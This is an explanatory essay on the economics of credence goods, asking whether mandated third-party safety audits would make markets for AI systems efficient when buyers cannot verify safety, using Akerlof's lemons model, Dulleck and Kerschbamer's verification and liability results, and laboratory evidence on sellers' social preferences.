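# Do mandated safety audits make AI markets efficient when buyers cannot verify quality?

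## Why buyers cannot verify the safety of an AI system

A credence good is a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the usual example, and medical treatment is another. A patient who recovers cannot tell whether a cheaper treatment would have worked as well. Economists have studied these markets since the 1970s because the seller knows more than the buyer and can profit from it.

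Much of the safety of an artificial intelligence (AI) system fits this description. A hospital that buys one can compare prices and try the product, but it cannot see how much work the developer (the firm that built the system) put into preventing rare failures or criminal misuse. One possible remedy is a safety audit, in which someone other than the developer examines the developer's safety claims or systems. A legislature can require such audits by law. Whether that requirement would improve the market depends on what buyers cannot see and what harm their ignorance causes.

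### Search, experience and credence goods

The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities from experience qualities in 1970. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restated the distinction with two examples. The style of a dress is a search quality, which the buyer can judge by inspection before paying. The taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality, which he learns by eating it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, with repair services as their typical case. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, name two elements of the problem. The customer lacks the expertise to assess what he needs, and it is cheaper for one firm to do both the diagnosis and the repair, so whoever tells him what is wrong also sells him the repair.

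Nelson was interested in advertising, which shows why the classification matters. A shop gains little by misdescribing a dress, because the customer sees the dress before paying. A cannery that misdescribes its tuna may make one sale, but then the customer's main recourse is to stop buying. Neither check works on a credence quality, because the buyer never finds out that the description was false.

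Most products combine several kinds of quality. A shopper can see the price of canned tuna before buying it and learns the taste by eating it, but he can never tell from the can whether the crew used dolphin-friendly methods, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists as a credence attribute. AI systems also combine these kinds of quality. A buyer can see a system's price before purchase, and its speed too if he tries it. A firm whose staff ask the system a few hundred ordinary questions each week soon learns how often it gets them wrong. But the buyer still cannot see how well the system resists rare failures and misuse.

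A buyer cannot learn how safe an AI system is just by using it, because serious failures can be too rare to observe. Suppose one system fails badly once in 10,000 tasks and another once in 100,000. A buyer who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no bad failure with the worse system and a 99 per cent chance with the better one. A clean record is therefore almost no help in telling them apart, even though one fails badly ten times as often. The risk of misuse is even harder to judge from ordinary use, because an attacker searches for an input that breaks the safeguards, and an honest buyer has no reason to type it.

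The sorting depends on the buyer as well as the product. A company that runs ten million tasks will see rare failures and learn from them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that a customer who can diagnose the problem himself, such as a patient with medical training, may have no credence problem. A bank with its own AI security team can judge a system's safety better than a dental practice can, but even the bank cannot see what happened inside the developer's laboratory before release.

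### Hidden quality and hidden effort

A buyer may not know what a product is like or what the seller did. Akerlof (1970) analysed the first problem in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of used cars. Owners know from driving whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep their cars. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

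In his numerical example, the process ends with no trade. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars of quality 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of ½ and is worth ¾ to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. The same happens at any other price *p*, because the average quality is *p*/2 and a buyer values that at 3*p*/4, which is less than *p*. If both sides could see the quality and the buyers had enough money, all the cars would be sold, at an average gain of half a unit each.

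Economists call that outcome efficient because it produces the largest total gain to buyers and sellers, and to third parties where an analysis counts them. Efficiency does not depend on how buyers and sellers divide the gain, so a high price is not inefficient in itself. It is inefficient when a sale that would have benefited both sides does not take place.

Hidden effort causes a similar loss. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital would pay $100,000 more for an AI system if the developer tested it thoroughly against rare failures, and that the tests would cost the developer $40,000. Testing would create a gain of $60,000 for the two sides to share. But if the hospital cannot tell whether the developer ran the tests, a developer interested only in profit will take the extra payment and skip them. The hospital foresees this and offers nothing extra, so the tests do not happen. In Akerlof's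 market, good cars exist but their owners do not sell them, whereas here the well-tested system is never produced.

AI safety involves both problems, but effort matters more because developers decide how much to spend on testing and research. Akerlof linked the two problems when he wrote that, where buyers judge a product by the average of its class, the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers and only slightly to the seller who supplied it. If a developer's careful work only improves the public's opinion of AI systems in general, the developer pays for all of that work but shares the benefit with its rivals.

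Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave two further unknowns, an expert's ability and diagnostic effort, out of their model because they consider them less specific to credence goods. These are hard to leave out for AI, because a large part of what a buyer would like to know is how diligently the developer looked for dangerous behaviour.

### Three ways to cheat the buyer

Dulleck and colleagues define the frauds of a credence market with a car owner who brings his vehicle to a garage.

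*Undertreatment* means providing less than the buyer needs. A mechanic, for example, does a small repair when the car needs a large one, so the car still does not run properly and the time and material are wasted. For AI, it means doing too little safety work for how the buyer uses the system.

*Overtreatment* means providing costlier quality than the buyer needs. A mechanic overtreats a car owner by replacing an engine that needed only an adjustment. The car runs, and the owner notices no difference, but the extra work cost more than it was worth to him. A developer would overtreat a buyer by selling him the safeguards of a medical system for a tool that sorts recipes.

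*Overcharging* means billing for a higher quality than the seller provided, as when the mechanic charges for a filter he never changed. This moves money from buyer to seller without any immediate loss of efficiency. Dulleck and Kerschbamer still consider it inefficient in the long run, because people who remember inflated bills put off repairs and medical check-ups they need. A developer that charges for extensive safety testing but carries out only part of it is overcharging. If that part is too small for the buyer's purpose, the developer is also undertreating the buyer.

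There is some evidence that experts exploit their customers' ignorance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was one third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. They also cite an estimate from a US Department of Transportation survey that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. The Swiss figure is suggestive rather than conclusive, since doctors' families may differ from other people in health and habits. Both findings concern overtreatment, the fraud that Darby and Karni expected to persist under competition. The worry about AI is mostly undertreatment. This is plausibly because the owner of an undertreated car brings it back to the garage within the week, so a mechanic who wants to cheat does better by doing too much, while an undertreated AI system may run for years before anyone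 finds out.

### When a failure becomes public

Buyers sometimes do find out that an AI system is unsafe. For example, newspapers might report that a widely used system gave customers' records to a stranger who worded his request oddly. Every later buyer would then know something that no buyer could have learned from their own use. Such cases raise the question of whether safety was ever a credence attribute, or only an experience attribute that takes a long time to show.

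The second description fits the weakness in the news better, and a definition of credence goods that required buyers to remain ignorant forever would have to exclude it. Few economists require that. Dulleck and colleagues report one definition in which credence qualities are those that are *expensive* to judge even after purchase, so buyers may still discover them. Under the definition they adopt, the customer may well see that his problem persists. If a car breaks down again on the way home, for example, the owner learns that the repair was insufficient. Car repair is still a credence good, because when the car runs well, the owner does not know whether he needed everything he paid for.

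Buyers also learn less from the news than it may seem. They learn that one safeguard failed, which can happen even to a careful developer. They learn little about the system's other weaknesses, and nothing about a rival's system that nobody has attacked yet. Once the developer repairs the fault and releases a new version, buyers are again choosing a product with an unknown record. The news also comes too late for the people whose records the stranger now has, and where the failure is irreversible, no later purchase can correct it.

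### The mechanic and the organic farm

Economists use the term "credence good" for two different situations, which Dulleck and colleagues distinguish. In the first, the buyer does not know what he needs, so the seller diagnoses it for each buyer, as a mechanic or doctor does. The buyer can tell afterwards whether the result was good enough. In the second, the buyer knows what he wants, such as vegetables from an organic farm or electricity from a low-emissions plant, but cannot observe either whether he got it or any benefit from it. The farmer grows one crop in the same way for everybody, without diagnosing what each buyer needs.

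A developer does most of the safety work on a general AI model before any particular buyer appears. It trains the model, tests it for dangerous behaviour and protects it against theft, and the result is the same for a hospital as for a recipe tool. This single level of safety can be too low for one customer and needlessly expensive for another, even if the developer deceives neither.

The mechanic's situation arises later, when a system is deployed for a particular use. A clinic that wants to summarise patients' notes may not know whether it needs human review of every summary, extra filters, or a restricted version of the model. It asks the supplier, who also sells the filters. Chiu and Karni regard this combination of diagnosis and sale as crucial, and it allows the supplier both to recommend too much and to provide too little.

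The difference affects how much an inspector can help the buyer. An inspector who confirms that a farm is organic tells the shopper all he wanted to know, but one who confirms that a mechanic replaced an engine doesn't tell the owner whether the old one was sound. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) and Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) modelled cases like the mechanic's, so their results apply most directly to AI systems that a supplier fits to a buyer's use, and only by analogy to the underlying AI model.

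### The argument reaches AI developers

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, was an early application of these ideas to AI. They began with the standard economics of product safety. If buyers know how safe products are, they pay less for unsafe ones, so companies invest in safety to keep customers. If buyers cannot find out, companies have a reason to invest too little. Passengers cannot evaluate aviation software, and the researchers expected buyers of complex machine-learning models to have the same difficulty, especially since even specialists struggle to explain a neural network's decisions. Buyers could track failures after release, but the researchers warned that this "wait and see" strategy would leave both buyers and the public exposed in the meantime.

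This was one step in a longer argument about competition, in which developers cut safety work for fear that a faster rival will overtake them. Askell and colleagues listed harm to people outside the sale as a separate reason for underinvestment in safety. They assumed that companies care only about profit, which they said they did not believe, and this gave them something close to a worst case. They reasoned from product-safety economics and did not measure what buyers of AI systems know, so their paper is more useful for explaining the problem than for estimating its size.

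In the theory of credence goods, the expert knows the truth and the customer does not. Askell and colleagues thought that AI developers might not know it either, because failures of neural networks are hard to predict and no one can try every possible input. They added that an overconfident developer may underinvest in safety without meaning to cheat anybody. An outsider who checks such a developer's work can confirm which tests it ran, but cannot learn the remaining risk from people who do not know it.

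Even so, the hospital's $60,000 is worth pursuing. It can be lost simply because the developer knows whether it ran the tests and the hospital does not. An audit could give the hospital that information, and a legal duty could extend audits to every developer. Would mandatory audits produce the gains that buyers and sellers now miss?

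## Why verified quality should make the market efficient

The main reason to expect those gains is Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 model. They showed that a buyer can get the right quality without ever learning which quality is right for him, as long as he can verify what the seller provided. A profit-seeking seller will then post prices under which she gains nothing by cheating him.

### How a sale works in the model

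A buyer has a problem that is either minor or major, and he does not know which. The seller offers two qualities of service. The low quality fixes only a minor problem, while the high quality fixes either but costs her more. (Economists in this field call the seller "she" and the buyer "he" to keep the two apart.) A sale has five steps:

1. The seller posts a price for each quality.
2. The buyer sees both prices and decides whether to enter, which means leaving the problem in her hands. If he stays out, each of them gets only what they could earn elsewhere.
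3. If he enters, the seller examines the problem and learns which quality he needs.
4. She provides one of the two qualities.
5. She charges one of the two posted prices.

The payoffs are simple, and Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck, in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, write them in two lines. Let *p* be the price the seller charges, *c* the cost of the quality she provides, and *v* the value to the buyer of having his problem solved. Then:

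- the seller receives *p* − *c*;
- the buyer receives *v* − *p* if the quality was sufficient, and −*p* if it was not.

These formulas don't tie the price to the quality, so the seller can undertreat, overtreat or overcharge. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that the buyer is satisfied in three of the four combinations of need and quality. He learns what he needed only in the fourth, when he had a major problem and received the low quality.

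Most laboratory work on these markets uses the numbers that Dulleck and colleagues chose in 2011. The buyer has a major problem with probability 0.5, and solving his problem is worth 10 to him. Low quality costs the seller 2, high quality costs her 6, and prices are whole numbers from 1 to 11. If there is no sale, buyer and seller each get 1.6. Honest service therefore costs 4 on average and is worth 10, so a sale can create 6 in total, compared with 3.2 without a sale.

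### A lone seller whom nobody can check

Suppose there is one seller, and the buyer cannot verify which quality she provided. Whatever prices she posts, she earns most by providing low quality and charging for high quality. The buyer expects this. Low quality solves his problem half the time, so it is worth 5 to him on average, and he gets 1.6 if he stays out. He will enter only if the higher price is at most 3.4. But at 3.4 the seller would earn 1.4, which is less than the 1.6 she gets if he stays out. No sale takes place, and together they lose the 2.8 that honest service would have added.

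The seller loses from this as well, because the buyer has no reason to believe a promise of honest service.

A market like this does not always close. If a solved problem were worth 20 instead of 10, the buyer would enter at a price of 8 even though he expected the low quality every time. Every buyer with a major problem would then be left with it unsolved, so a busy market does not prove that sellers are providing the right quality.

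### What verification changes

*Verifiability* means that the buyer can confirm which quality the seller provided, but not whether he needed that quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer illustrate it with the everyday advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. The old part shows that the mechanic replaced something, and a safety audit gives the buyer of an AI system the same kind of evidence.

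In the model, verification forces a seller to charge the price of the quality she provided, so she can no longer overcharge, but she can still provide the wrong quality. Verification even creates a temptation to overtreat. A mechanic whose customer cannot check the work has no reason to fit an unnecessary engine, because he can bill for one without fitting it. Once the customer can check, the mechanic has to fit the engine to get paid for it.

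Whether the seller gives in to that temptation depends on her mark-ups, meaning price minus cost on each quality. Consider three pairs of prices that differ only in the price of the high quality:

| Posted prices (low, high) | Profit on low quality | Profit on high quality | What she provides | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 9) | 4 | 3 | always low | −1 |
| (6, 10) | 4 | 4 | what he needs | 2 |
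| (6, 11) | 4 | 5 | always high | −1 |

At (6, 9) the low quality is more profitable, so the seller provides it to everybody. At (6, 11) she provides the high quality to everybody. She earns the same profit from either quality only at (6, 10), a pair of *equal-mark-up prices*. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that a seller who charges such prices gives the buyer what he needs. The buyer can calculate these profits before he enters, so he knows what she will do at each pair of prices.

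The seller posts equal mark-up prices because they earn her the most. If her prices would lead her to always provide low quality, the buyer would pay at most 3 and she would earn 1. If they would lead her to always provide high quality, he would pay at most 8 and she would earn 2. If she charges 6 for low quality and 10 for high quality, she earns 4. The buyer then pays 8 on average, always has his problem solved, and is still slightly better off than if he had stayed out.

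This works because mistreatment wastes money, and a lone seller bears the waste herself. Always providing the low quality wastes an average of 3 per sale, because half the buyers miss out on a solution worth 10 while the seller saves only 4. Always providing the high quality wastes an average of 2, because half the buyers get work that costs 4 more than they needed. A buyer who foresees the waste offers that much less. The seller therefore wants to convince him that she will not cheat, and she can do so with equal-mark-up prices, without relying on his trust.

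### Liability reaches the same total by another route

*Liability* means that the seller must provide a quality that solves the buyer's problem or pay for the resulting harm. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's stricter model, a seller cannot provide low quality to a buyer who needs high quality.

Suppose the lone seller now faces liability but no verification. Buyers know she will bill everyone at her higher price, so they consider only that price and accept up to 8. She earns 6 from a buyer with a minor problem, who gets the low quality, and 2 from a buyer with a major problem, who gets the high quality. On average she earns 4 and the buyer gains 2, the same as under verification. She overcharges everyone with a minor problem, but no efficiency is lost because the buyers expected this when they agreed to the price.

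The total is the same, but the seller has a different reason to treat the buyer properly. Under liability, if his problem is minor, she provides the low quality because the high one would cost her 4 more and bring in no extra revenue. If his problem is major, the law requires her to provide the high quality. Under verification alone, she earns the same profit from either quality, so the outcome depends on which one she chooses when she has no financial reason to prefer either.

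When both rules apply, the seller can choose from more prices. Posting (6, 10), (7, 9) or (8, 8) works equally well. At (7, 9) she earns 5 on the low quality and 3 on the high one, so she has no reason to overtreat. She would like to undertreat, but liability forbids it. Under verification alone, lowering the high price from 10 to 9 leads her to undertreat every buyer with a major problem.

### Four sellers instead of one

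Competition changes who receives the gain. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) analyzes a version in which four sellers post prices to four buyers and a seller with no buyers earns nothing. If every seller posts (6, 10), one of them can switch to (5, 9), keep her mark-ups equal and take all the buyers. The others respond, and prices fall to (3, 7), where each seller earns 1 on a sale. Prices stop there because a further cut to (2, 6) would leave a seller with no profit.

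A seller could try to win buyers by cutting only her price for the high quality, but buyers would expect her to provide the low quality instead. At (3, 6), for instance, she would always provide the low quality, which leaves a buyer with 2 on average, compared with 5 at (3, 7). Competition therefore lowers prices while sellers keep equal mark-ups.

The table shows the average payoffs from one sale. The rows with four sellers follow Erlei's version.

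| Sellers | Rule | Prices | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | neither | no sale | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| One | verification | (6, 10) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| One | liability | 8 for everything | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Four | neither | 3 for everything | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Four | verification | (3, 7) | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Four | liability | 5 for everything | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Without either rule, the four sellers trade, because a seller who refuses would earn nothing. But they provide only the low quality, and the market creates 12 across the four sales, half of the 24 it could create.

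The exact prices depend on small details, such as what a seller earns without buyers. In Dulleck and colleagues' version she still collects 1.6, so she loses less if higher prices drive buyers away. Each seller then posts (3, 7) with probability 0.839 and (4, 8) otherwise. Under liability, the high price is 5 with the same probability and 6 otherwise. Buyers still get the right quality in every case.

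A policy meant to help buyers therefore needs competition as well as verification. In the one-seller case, the buyer's payoff of 2 exceeds his outside option of 1.6 only because prices are whole numbers. If the seller could post any price, she would leave him with 1.6 and keep the whole gain. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, reach a similar result in a different model, where a third party sometimes monitors a lone seller's advice and forces her to report her diagnosis truthfully. More monitoring generally does not benefit the buyer as long as the seller sets the prices, because she charges more for advice he can trust. Such a market can still be efficient, but someone who supports audits to protect buyers may also care who gets the gain.

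### The assumptions behind the result

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that the market is efficient if all buyers are alike, if each buyer is committed to the seller who diagnoses him, and if verifiability or liability holds. They then drop these assumptions to see what goes wrong.

**Buyers are alike.** In the basic model, every buyer has the same chance of a major problem and values a solution equally. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that this is never strictly true. When buyers differ, a lone seller may set her prices so high that the buyers most likely to need the high quality stay away, although serving them would be worthwhile. If she can post several price lists, she offers honest diagnosis to the buyers who probably have minor problems and sells the rest the high quality at a bargain price, without a serious diagnosis. If she diagnosed the second group honestly too, at a price they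 would accept, the first group would switch to that cheaper list.

*Too Much or Too Little?* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov, 2023) likewise finds too much quality when buyers differ mainly in the expected cost of serving them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer report undertreatment when buyers differ in how much they value a solution. Both distortions require a seller with market power and disappear when sellers compete on price.

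**The buyer is committed.** The buyer stays with the seller who diagnosed the problem. This assumption is reasonable if a mechanic has to open the gearbox to find the fault, and less so if a second opinion is cheap.

Suppose a diagnosis costs the buyer 1, sellers are liable, nobody can verify the work, and competition has driven the single price to its average cost of 4. A rival can then advertise minor repairs alone at 2.50. Buyers try her first and go elsewhere if their problem is major. The other sellers are left with the major problems, which cost 6, so they have to raise their price to 6. Half the buyers now pay for two diagnoses, which wastes 0.50 per buyer. Verification prevents this, because each quality can then sell for close to its own cost and buyers with minor problems no longer subsidise the others. With verification, Dulleck and Kerschbamer can drop the commitment assumption.

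**Verifiability or liability holds.** Without verifiability, sellers overcharge, and without liability, they may undertreat. The right prices can correct either problem if only one rule is missing. If both are missing, no prices help, and either a lone seller finds no buyer or the market provides only the low quality.

### The same sale with an AI developer

The clinic that wants to summarise patients' notes does not know what safeguards it needs. Light safety work, meaning standard filters and a short test, may be enough. Or the clinic may need extensive work, with tests on its own records, a search for rare errors and a way for staff to review doubtful summaries. The clinic considers the two equally likely. The developer can tell which is needed once it has looked at the notes.

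Light work costs the developer $20,000 and extensive work $60,000. A system is worth $100,000 to the clinic if it is safe enough for the clinic's use, and nothing otherwise. Each side could make $16,000 on another project.

If nobody can check the work, a developer interested only in profit does the light work and bills for the extensive work. The clinic would pay at most $34,000 for that, so the developer would earn at most $14,000, and they do not reach a deal. If an auditor can confirm which work the developer did, the developer charges $60,000 for light work and $100,000 for extensive work and earns $40,000 either way. It then has no financial reason to skimp or to frighten the clinic into buying tests it does not need.

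The auditor in this story never judges what the clinic needed. This makes the job far easier, because judging the need would mean repeating the developer's diagnosis. The story also leaves out the auditor's fee. The deal adds $28,000 to what the two sides could earn elsewhere, so an audit that cost more than that would do more harm than good, ignoring any harm to people outside the sale.

### Most safety work is a fixed cost

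The clinic example covers only the last stage of safety work. The theory fits less well with the larger part, which is the work on the underlying AI model. In the theory, the seller chooses quality and bears its cost separately for each buyer, but a developer pays for work on the underlying model once.

Suppose a safety programme for one AI model costs $40 million, and each of 1,000 clients would pay $60,000 more for a model that had gone through it. The programme is worth $60 million to them in total. Once the developer has paid for it, supplying the safer model to one more client costs nothing. The developer has no cheaper version to give to a single client, so it can cheat only by cutting the programme, which affects all its clients at once.

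Verification can still help here, and the mechanism is simpler. If an auditor confirms that the programme took place, clients pay the extra $60 million and the developer is $20 million better off. This does not require equal mark-ups or rely on anyone being honest out of indifference. But the clients have to know that they want the programme.

A fixed cost also complicates competition. At (3, 7) each sale covers its own cost, so sellers can survive on small margins. Two developers with equally well-tested models would undercut each other until the price approached the cost of one more sale, which is close to zero, and neither would recover its $40 million. If they foresaw this, one or both might not run the programme, so the price competition that passes the gains to buyers in the model could prevent the safety work here.

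The nearest thing to a fixed cost in this literature is capacity, which the economist Winand Emons studied in two papers that Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss. In his models, a seller pays in advance for capacity, such as a workshop's hours, and can then provide either quality at no further cost until the hours run out. In his 2001 paper, a lone seller behaves honestly if buyers can observe either her capacity or the treatment. Observing capacity is enough because she has already paid for the hours and can use them only to serve her customers properly. Trade collapses only when both are hidden.

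This is hard to apply to AI because Emons's seller commits her capacity irreversibly, while an AI developer can quickly move engineers and computers from safety tests to the next model. An auditor could not just confirm that the developer has a safety team and computing power set aside for it. The auditor would also have to check how the developer used them, which is close to checking the work itself.

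### Four premises

Where the theory does fit, the case for audits has four premises:

1. Audits stop false billing.
2. Sellers choose equal-mark-up prices.
3. A seller who is indifferent in money serves the buyer.
4. Buyers infer this from the prices, and so they enter.

The conclusion depends on all four. For example, if sellers post equal-mark-up prices but buyers do not understand what the prices imply, the buyers stay away and honest sellers have no customers.

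*Audits stop false billing.* In the model, verification is free and complete, so false billing is impossible. In practice, Dulleck and Kerschbamer note, even a replaced car part proves something only if it came from the customer's own car and he can recognise it as the part on his bill. Likewise, a safety test report helps the clinic only if the developer ran those tests on the version the clinic bought.

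*Sellers choose equal-mark-up prices.* The profit argument is strong, because a lone seller earns less at any other prices, but the evidence from real markets is weaker. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention garages that charge one hourly rate for every job, which they say might indicate uniform margins. But an hourly rate equalises profit per hour, not per job. A mechanic with a queue of customers gains nothing by stretching a repair, because he could spend the time on the next car. But in a quiet week, he earns more from a long repair than from a short one.

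*Buyers infer this from the prices.* To compare mark-ups, a buyer has to know what each quality costs the seller. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this "obviously a very strong assumption" and adopt it because they need it to reproduce earlier results. Even a small error about the cost can mislead the buyer. If the high quality cost 7, a seller who posted (6, 10) would earn 4 on the low quality and 3 on the high one, so she would undertreat everyone with a major problem. A buyer who believed the cost was 6 would calculate equal mark-ups of 4 and expect her to be honest. A clinic is unlikely to know what a developer spends on extensive tests, so an audit that confirmed the work but not its cost would leave this premise in doubt.

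Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that a seller who makes the same profit either way will act in the buyer's interest, and that everybody knows this. Without this assumption, their model has other outcomes, in which buyers believe that sellers with equal mark-ups will deliberately mistreat them, and act on that belief. They dismiss those outcomes as implausible because slight guilt about providing the wrong treatment would be enough to make such a seller honest.

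That defence is fair if guilt is the only feeling sellers have. But when no money is at stake, a slight wish to see the buyer do worse is just as able to make sellers act against the buyer's interest. The premise is about people's motives, and prices cannot make it true. Kerschbamer and colleagues looked to this premise for an explanation after laboratory markets with verification turned out no more efficient than markets without it.

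## How sellers' differing social preferences undo verification

In theory, either verification or liability makes the market efficient. When Dulleck and colleagues compared the two in a laboratory, liability worked almost as well as predicted, but verification did not help buyers who faced a single anonymous seller. Kerschbamer and colleagues traced the difference to sellers' *social preferences*, meaning that sellers care about other people's payoffs as well as their own. Some sellers wish the buyer well and some do not, and verification at equal-mark-up prices lets those who do not hurt the buyer at no cost to themselves.

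### Sixteen laboratory markets

The subjects were 936 undergraduates, who earned 14 euros on average for about an hour and a half. They played in groups of four buyers and four sellers, and everyone kept the same role for 16 rounds. Costs and values were those of the worked examples above. Dulleck and colleagues ran the market with and without verification, and with and without liability in the strict form that rules out undertreatment. They also varied two other features:

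- **Competition:** the buyer saw the prices of all four sellers and chose among them, instead of facing one whom the computer picked at random.
- **Reputation:** the buyer could recognise a seller he had met before, though he could not see how she had treated anyone else.

Each of the four features was present or absent, which makes 16 markets. After every round the buyer learned his payoff and could tell from it whether the seller had undertreated him.

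### Verification alone changed almost nothing

The four simplest markets had neither competition nor reputation. In the table, efficiency is the share of the possible gain from trade that buyers and sellers made, and undertreatment is the share of buyers with a major problem who got the low quality.

| | Neither rule | Verification | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
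| Efficiency | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Undertreatment | 53% | 60% | impossible | impossible |
| Seller's average profit | 2.69 | 2.58 | 3.44 | 3.10 |
| Buyer's average profit | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

The theory predicted no trade in the market without rules and full efficiency in the verified market. The market without rules did better than predicted and the verified market did much worse, so the two performed about equally badly. None of the differences between them in the table is statistically significant.

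Buyers in both markets would have been better off staying out, which paid 1.6, but they learned this slowly. After a satisfactory purchase, 57 per cent traded again in the next round, compared with only 32 per cent after an undertreatment. But a buyer with a minor problem gets a working solution even from a seller who cheats everybody, so many buyers had no bad experience to learn from.

Sellers differed a great deal. Without either rule, 27 per cent of them gave every buyer the right quality in all 16 rounds, although cheating would have earned them more each time. With verification, only 16 per cent did so, and 39 per cent provided the low quality every time.

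In theory, sellers should post equal-mark-up prices, but these appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of transactions in the verified market. The most common price pair was (6, 8), which sellers posted 38 per cent of the time. It looks fair because honest service gives the buyer and seller 4 each when the problem is minor and 2 each when it is major. But the seller makes 4 on low quality and only 2 on high quality, so she has a reason to undertreat. About 95 per cent of the price pairs in the verified market rewarded undertreatment in this way.

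Under liability, buyers paid 7.77 on average, compared with 7.08 in the market without rules, and sellers charged the high price for the low quality in 75 per cent of the cases where they could. Buyers were still much better off because they always got a solution. Sellers rarely overtreated buyers in any of the four markets.

### Several sellers whom buyers can recognise

The null result for verification comes from a market with one anonymous seller. Efficiency looks different in the other markets:

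| | Neither rule | Verification | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller, anonymous | 18% | 16% | 84% |
| One seller, recognisable | 27% | 30% | 72% |
| Four sellers, anonymous | 13% | 34% | 92% |
| Four sellers, recognisable | 14% | 46% | 96% |

Competition cut prices by about two points and brought buyers into the market. With verification, it raised trade from 50 to 88 per cent. Without liability or verification, it also increased trade, but the extra buyers mostly got low quality and efficiency did not improve.

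In the market without rules, reputation raised trade from 45 to 63 per cent and reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 per cent, but undertreatment did not change. Dulleck and colleagues point out that buyers in their experiment knew only their own history with a seller, and they leave open whether a public record of every seller's dealings would work better.

The last row of the table is the closest to AI, because a clinic can choose among several developers and knows their names. In that row, efficiency is 46 per cent with verification and 14 per cent without it, and undertreatment is 36 per cent with verification and 64 per cent without it. The paper's significance tests compare markets under the same rule, so they do not cover these differences. However, in a regression on all 16 markets, the combination of verification and reputation is associated with less undertreatment. The paper's summary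 that verification has "at best a minor" effect therefore understates its effect in this kind of market. Even with verification, though, more than half of the possible gain was lost, while nearly all of it was achieved under liability.

With both competition and liability, sellers earned about 1.2 on average, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by serving nobody. Students could put up with that for 16 rounds, but firms would eventually leave the market.

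### Five kinds of seller

Kerschbamer and colleagues set out to explain both surprising results, the poor one with verification and the fairly good one without it. They sort sellers by how each feels about the buyer's payoff, both when the seller earns at least as much as the buyer and when the seller earns less.

| Type of seller | When she is ahead or level | When she is behind |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | does not care what he gets | does not care what he gets |
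| Efficiency-loving | wants him to get more | wants him to get more |
| Spiteful | wants him to get less | wants him to get less |
| Inequality-averse | wants him to get more | wants him to get less |
| Inequality-loving | wants him to get less | wants him to get more |

An efficiency-loving seller will give up some profit to raise the buyer's payoff if the sacrifice is small enough, while a spiteful seller will give up some to lower it. An inequality-averse seller will give up some profit to bring the two payoffs closer together, so she helps the buyer when she is doing better and hurts the buyer when she is doing worse.

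The classification assumes that a seller always prefers more money for herself if the buyer's payoff stays the same, that her attitude to him depends only on which of them has the higher payoff, and that she values a gain for herself more than an equal gain for him. Kerschbamer and colleagues concede that the second assumption is strong. It leaves out sellers who treat buyers well because they promised to, and sellers who take revenge on rude buyers.

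### Why the same sellers help one market and spoil another

In a market without rules, a purely selfish seller already does the worst she can to the buyer, so a spiteful seller behaves no differently. Kindness, however, can improve that market. Undertreating a buyer saves the seller 4 points and leaves him 10 points worse off, so a seller who values his points at more than 0.4 of her own will not do it. This is why the market without rules did better than predicted.

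Equal-mark-up prices in a verified market reverse the situation. The theory already predicts that every buyer gets the right quality, so a kind seller cannot improve on that. But a spiteful seller, who wants the buyer to have less, can now act on that wish without losing profit. At (6, 10) she provides the high quality to buyers with minor problems and the low quality to buyers with major ones, and still earns 4 every time. No other prices would make her provide the right quality to every buyer. If one quality becomes profitable enough to outweigh her spite, she provides it to everybody.

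Liability without verification works regardless of the seller's social preferences. She bills the buyer the high price whether or not she overtreats him, so overtreating would cost her 4 and leave his payoff unchanged. Even a spiteful seller has no reason to do it. Kindness affects only how seller and buyer divide the gain, which may be why sellers passed up a quarter of their opportunities to overcharge.

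### A test in which the seller earns 2 whatever she does

To find out which types exist, Kerschbamer and colleagues looked for prices at which each type would behave differently. With these costs, only (4, 8) works. The seller earns 2 from either quality, so her choice affects only the buyer:

| Buyer's problem | She provides low quality | She provides high quality |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | seller 2, buyer 6 | seller 2, buyer 2 |
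| Major | seller 2, buyer −4 | seller 2, buyer 2 |

An efficiency-loving seller picks what is best for the buyer, low quality for a minor problem and high quality for a major one. A spiteful seller does the opposite. An inequality-averse seller provides high quality both times, because it always gives her and the buyer a payoff of 2 each. An inequality-loving seller provides low quality both times, because her payoff is then either 4 below the buyer's or 6 above it, and she prefers either gap to a tie.

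A selfish seller is indifferent and might do any of these things, so the test needs a second step that keeps the high price at 8 and changes the low price. At (5, 8), for example, the low quality earns the seller 3 instead of 2. If she still provides the high quality to a buyer with a major problem, she gives up 1 to raise his payoff from −5 to 2, which a selfish seller would not do.

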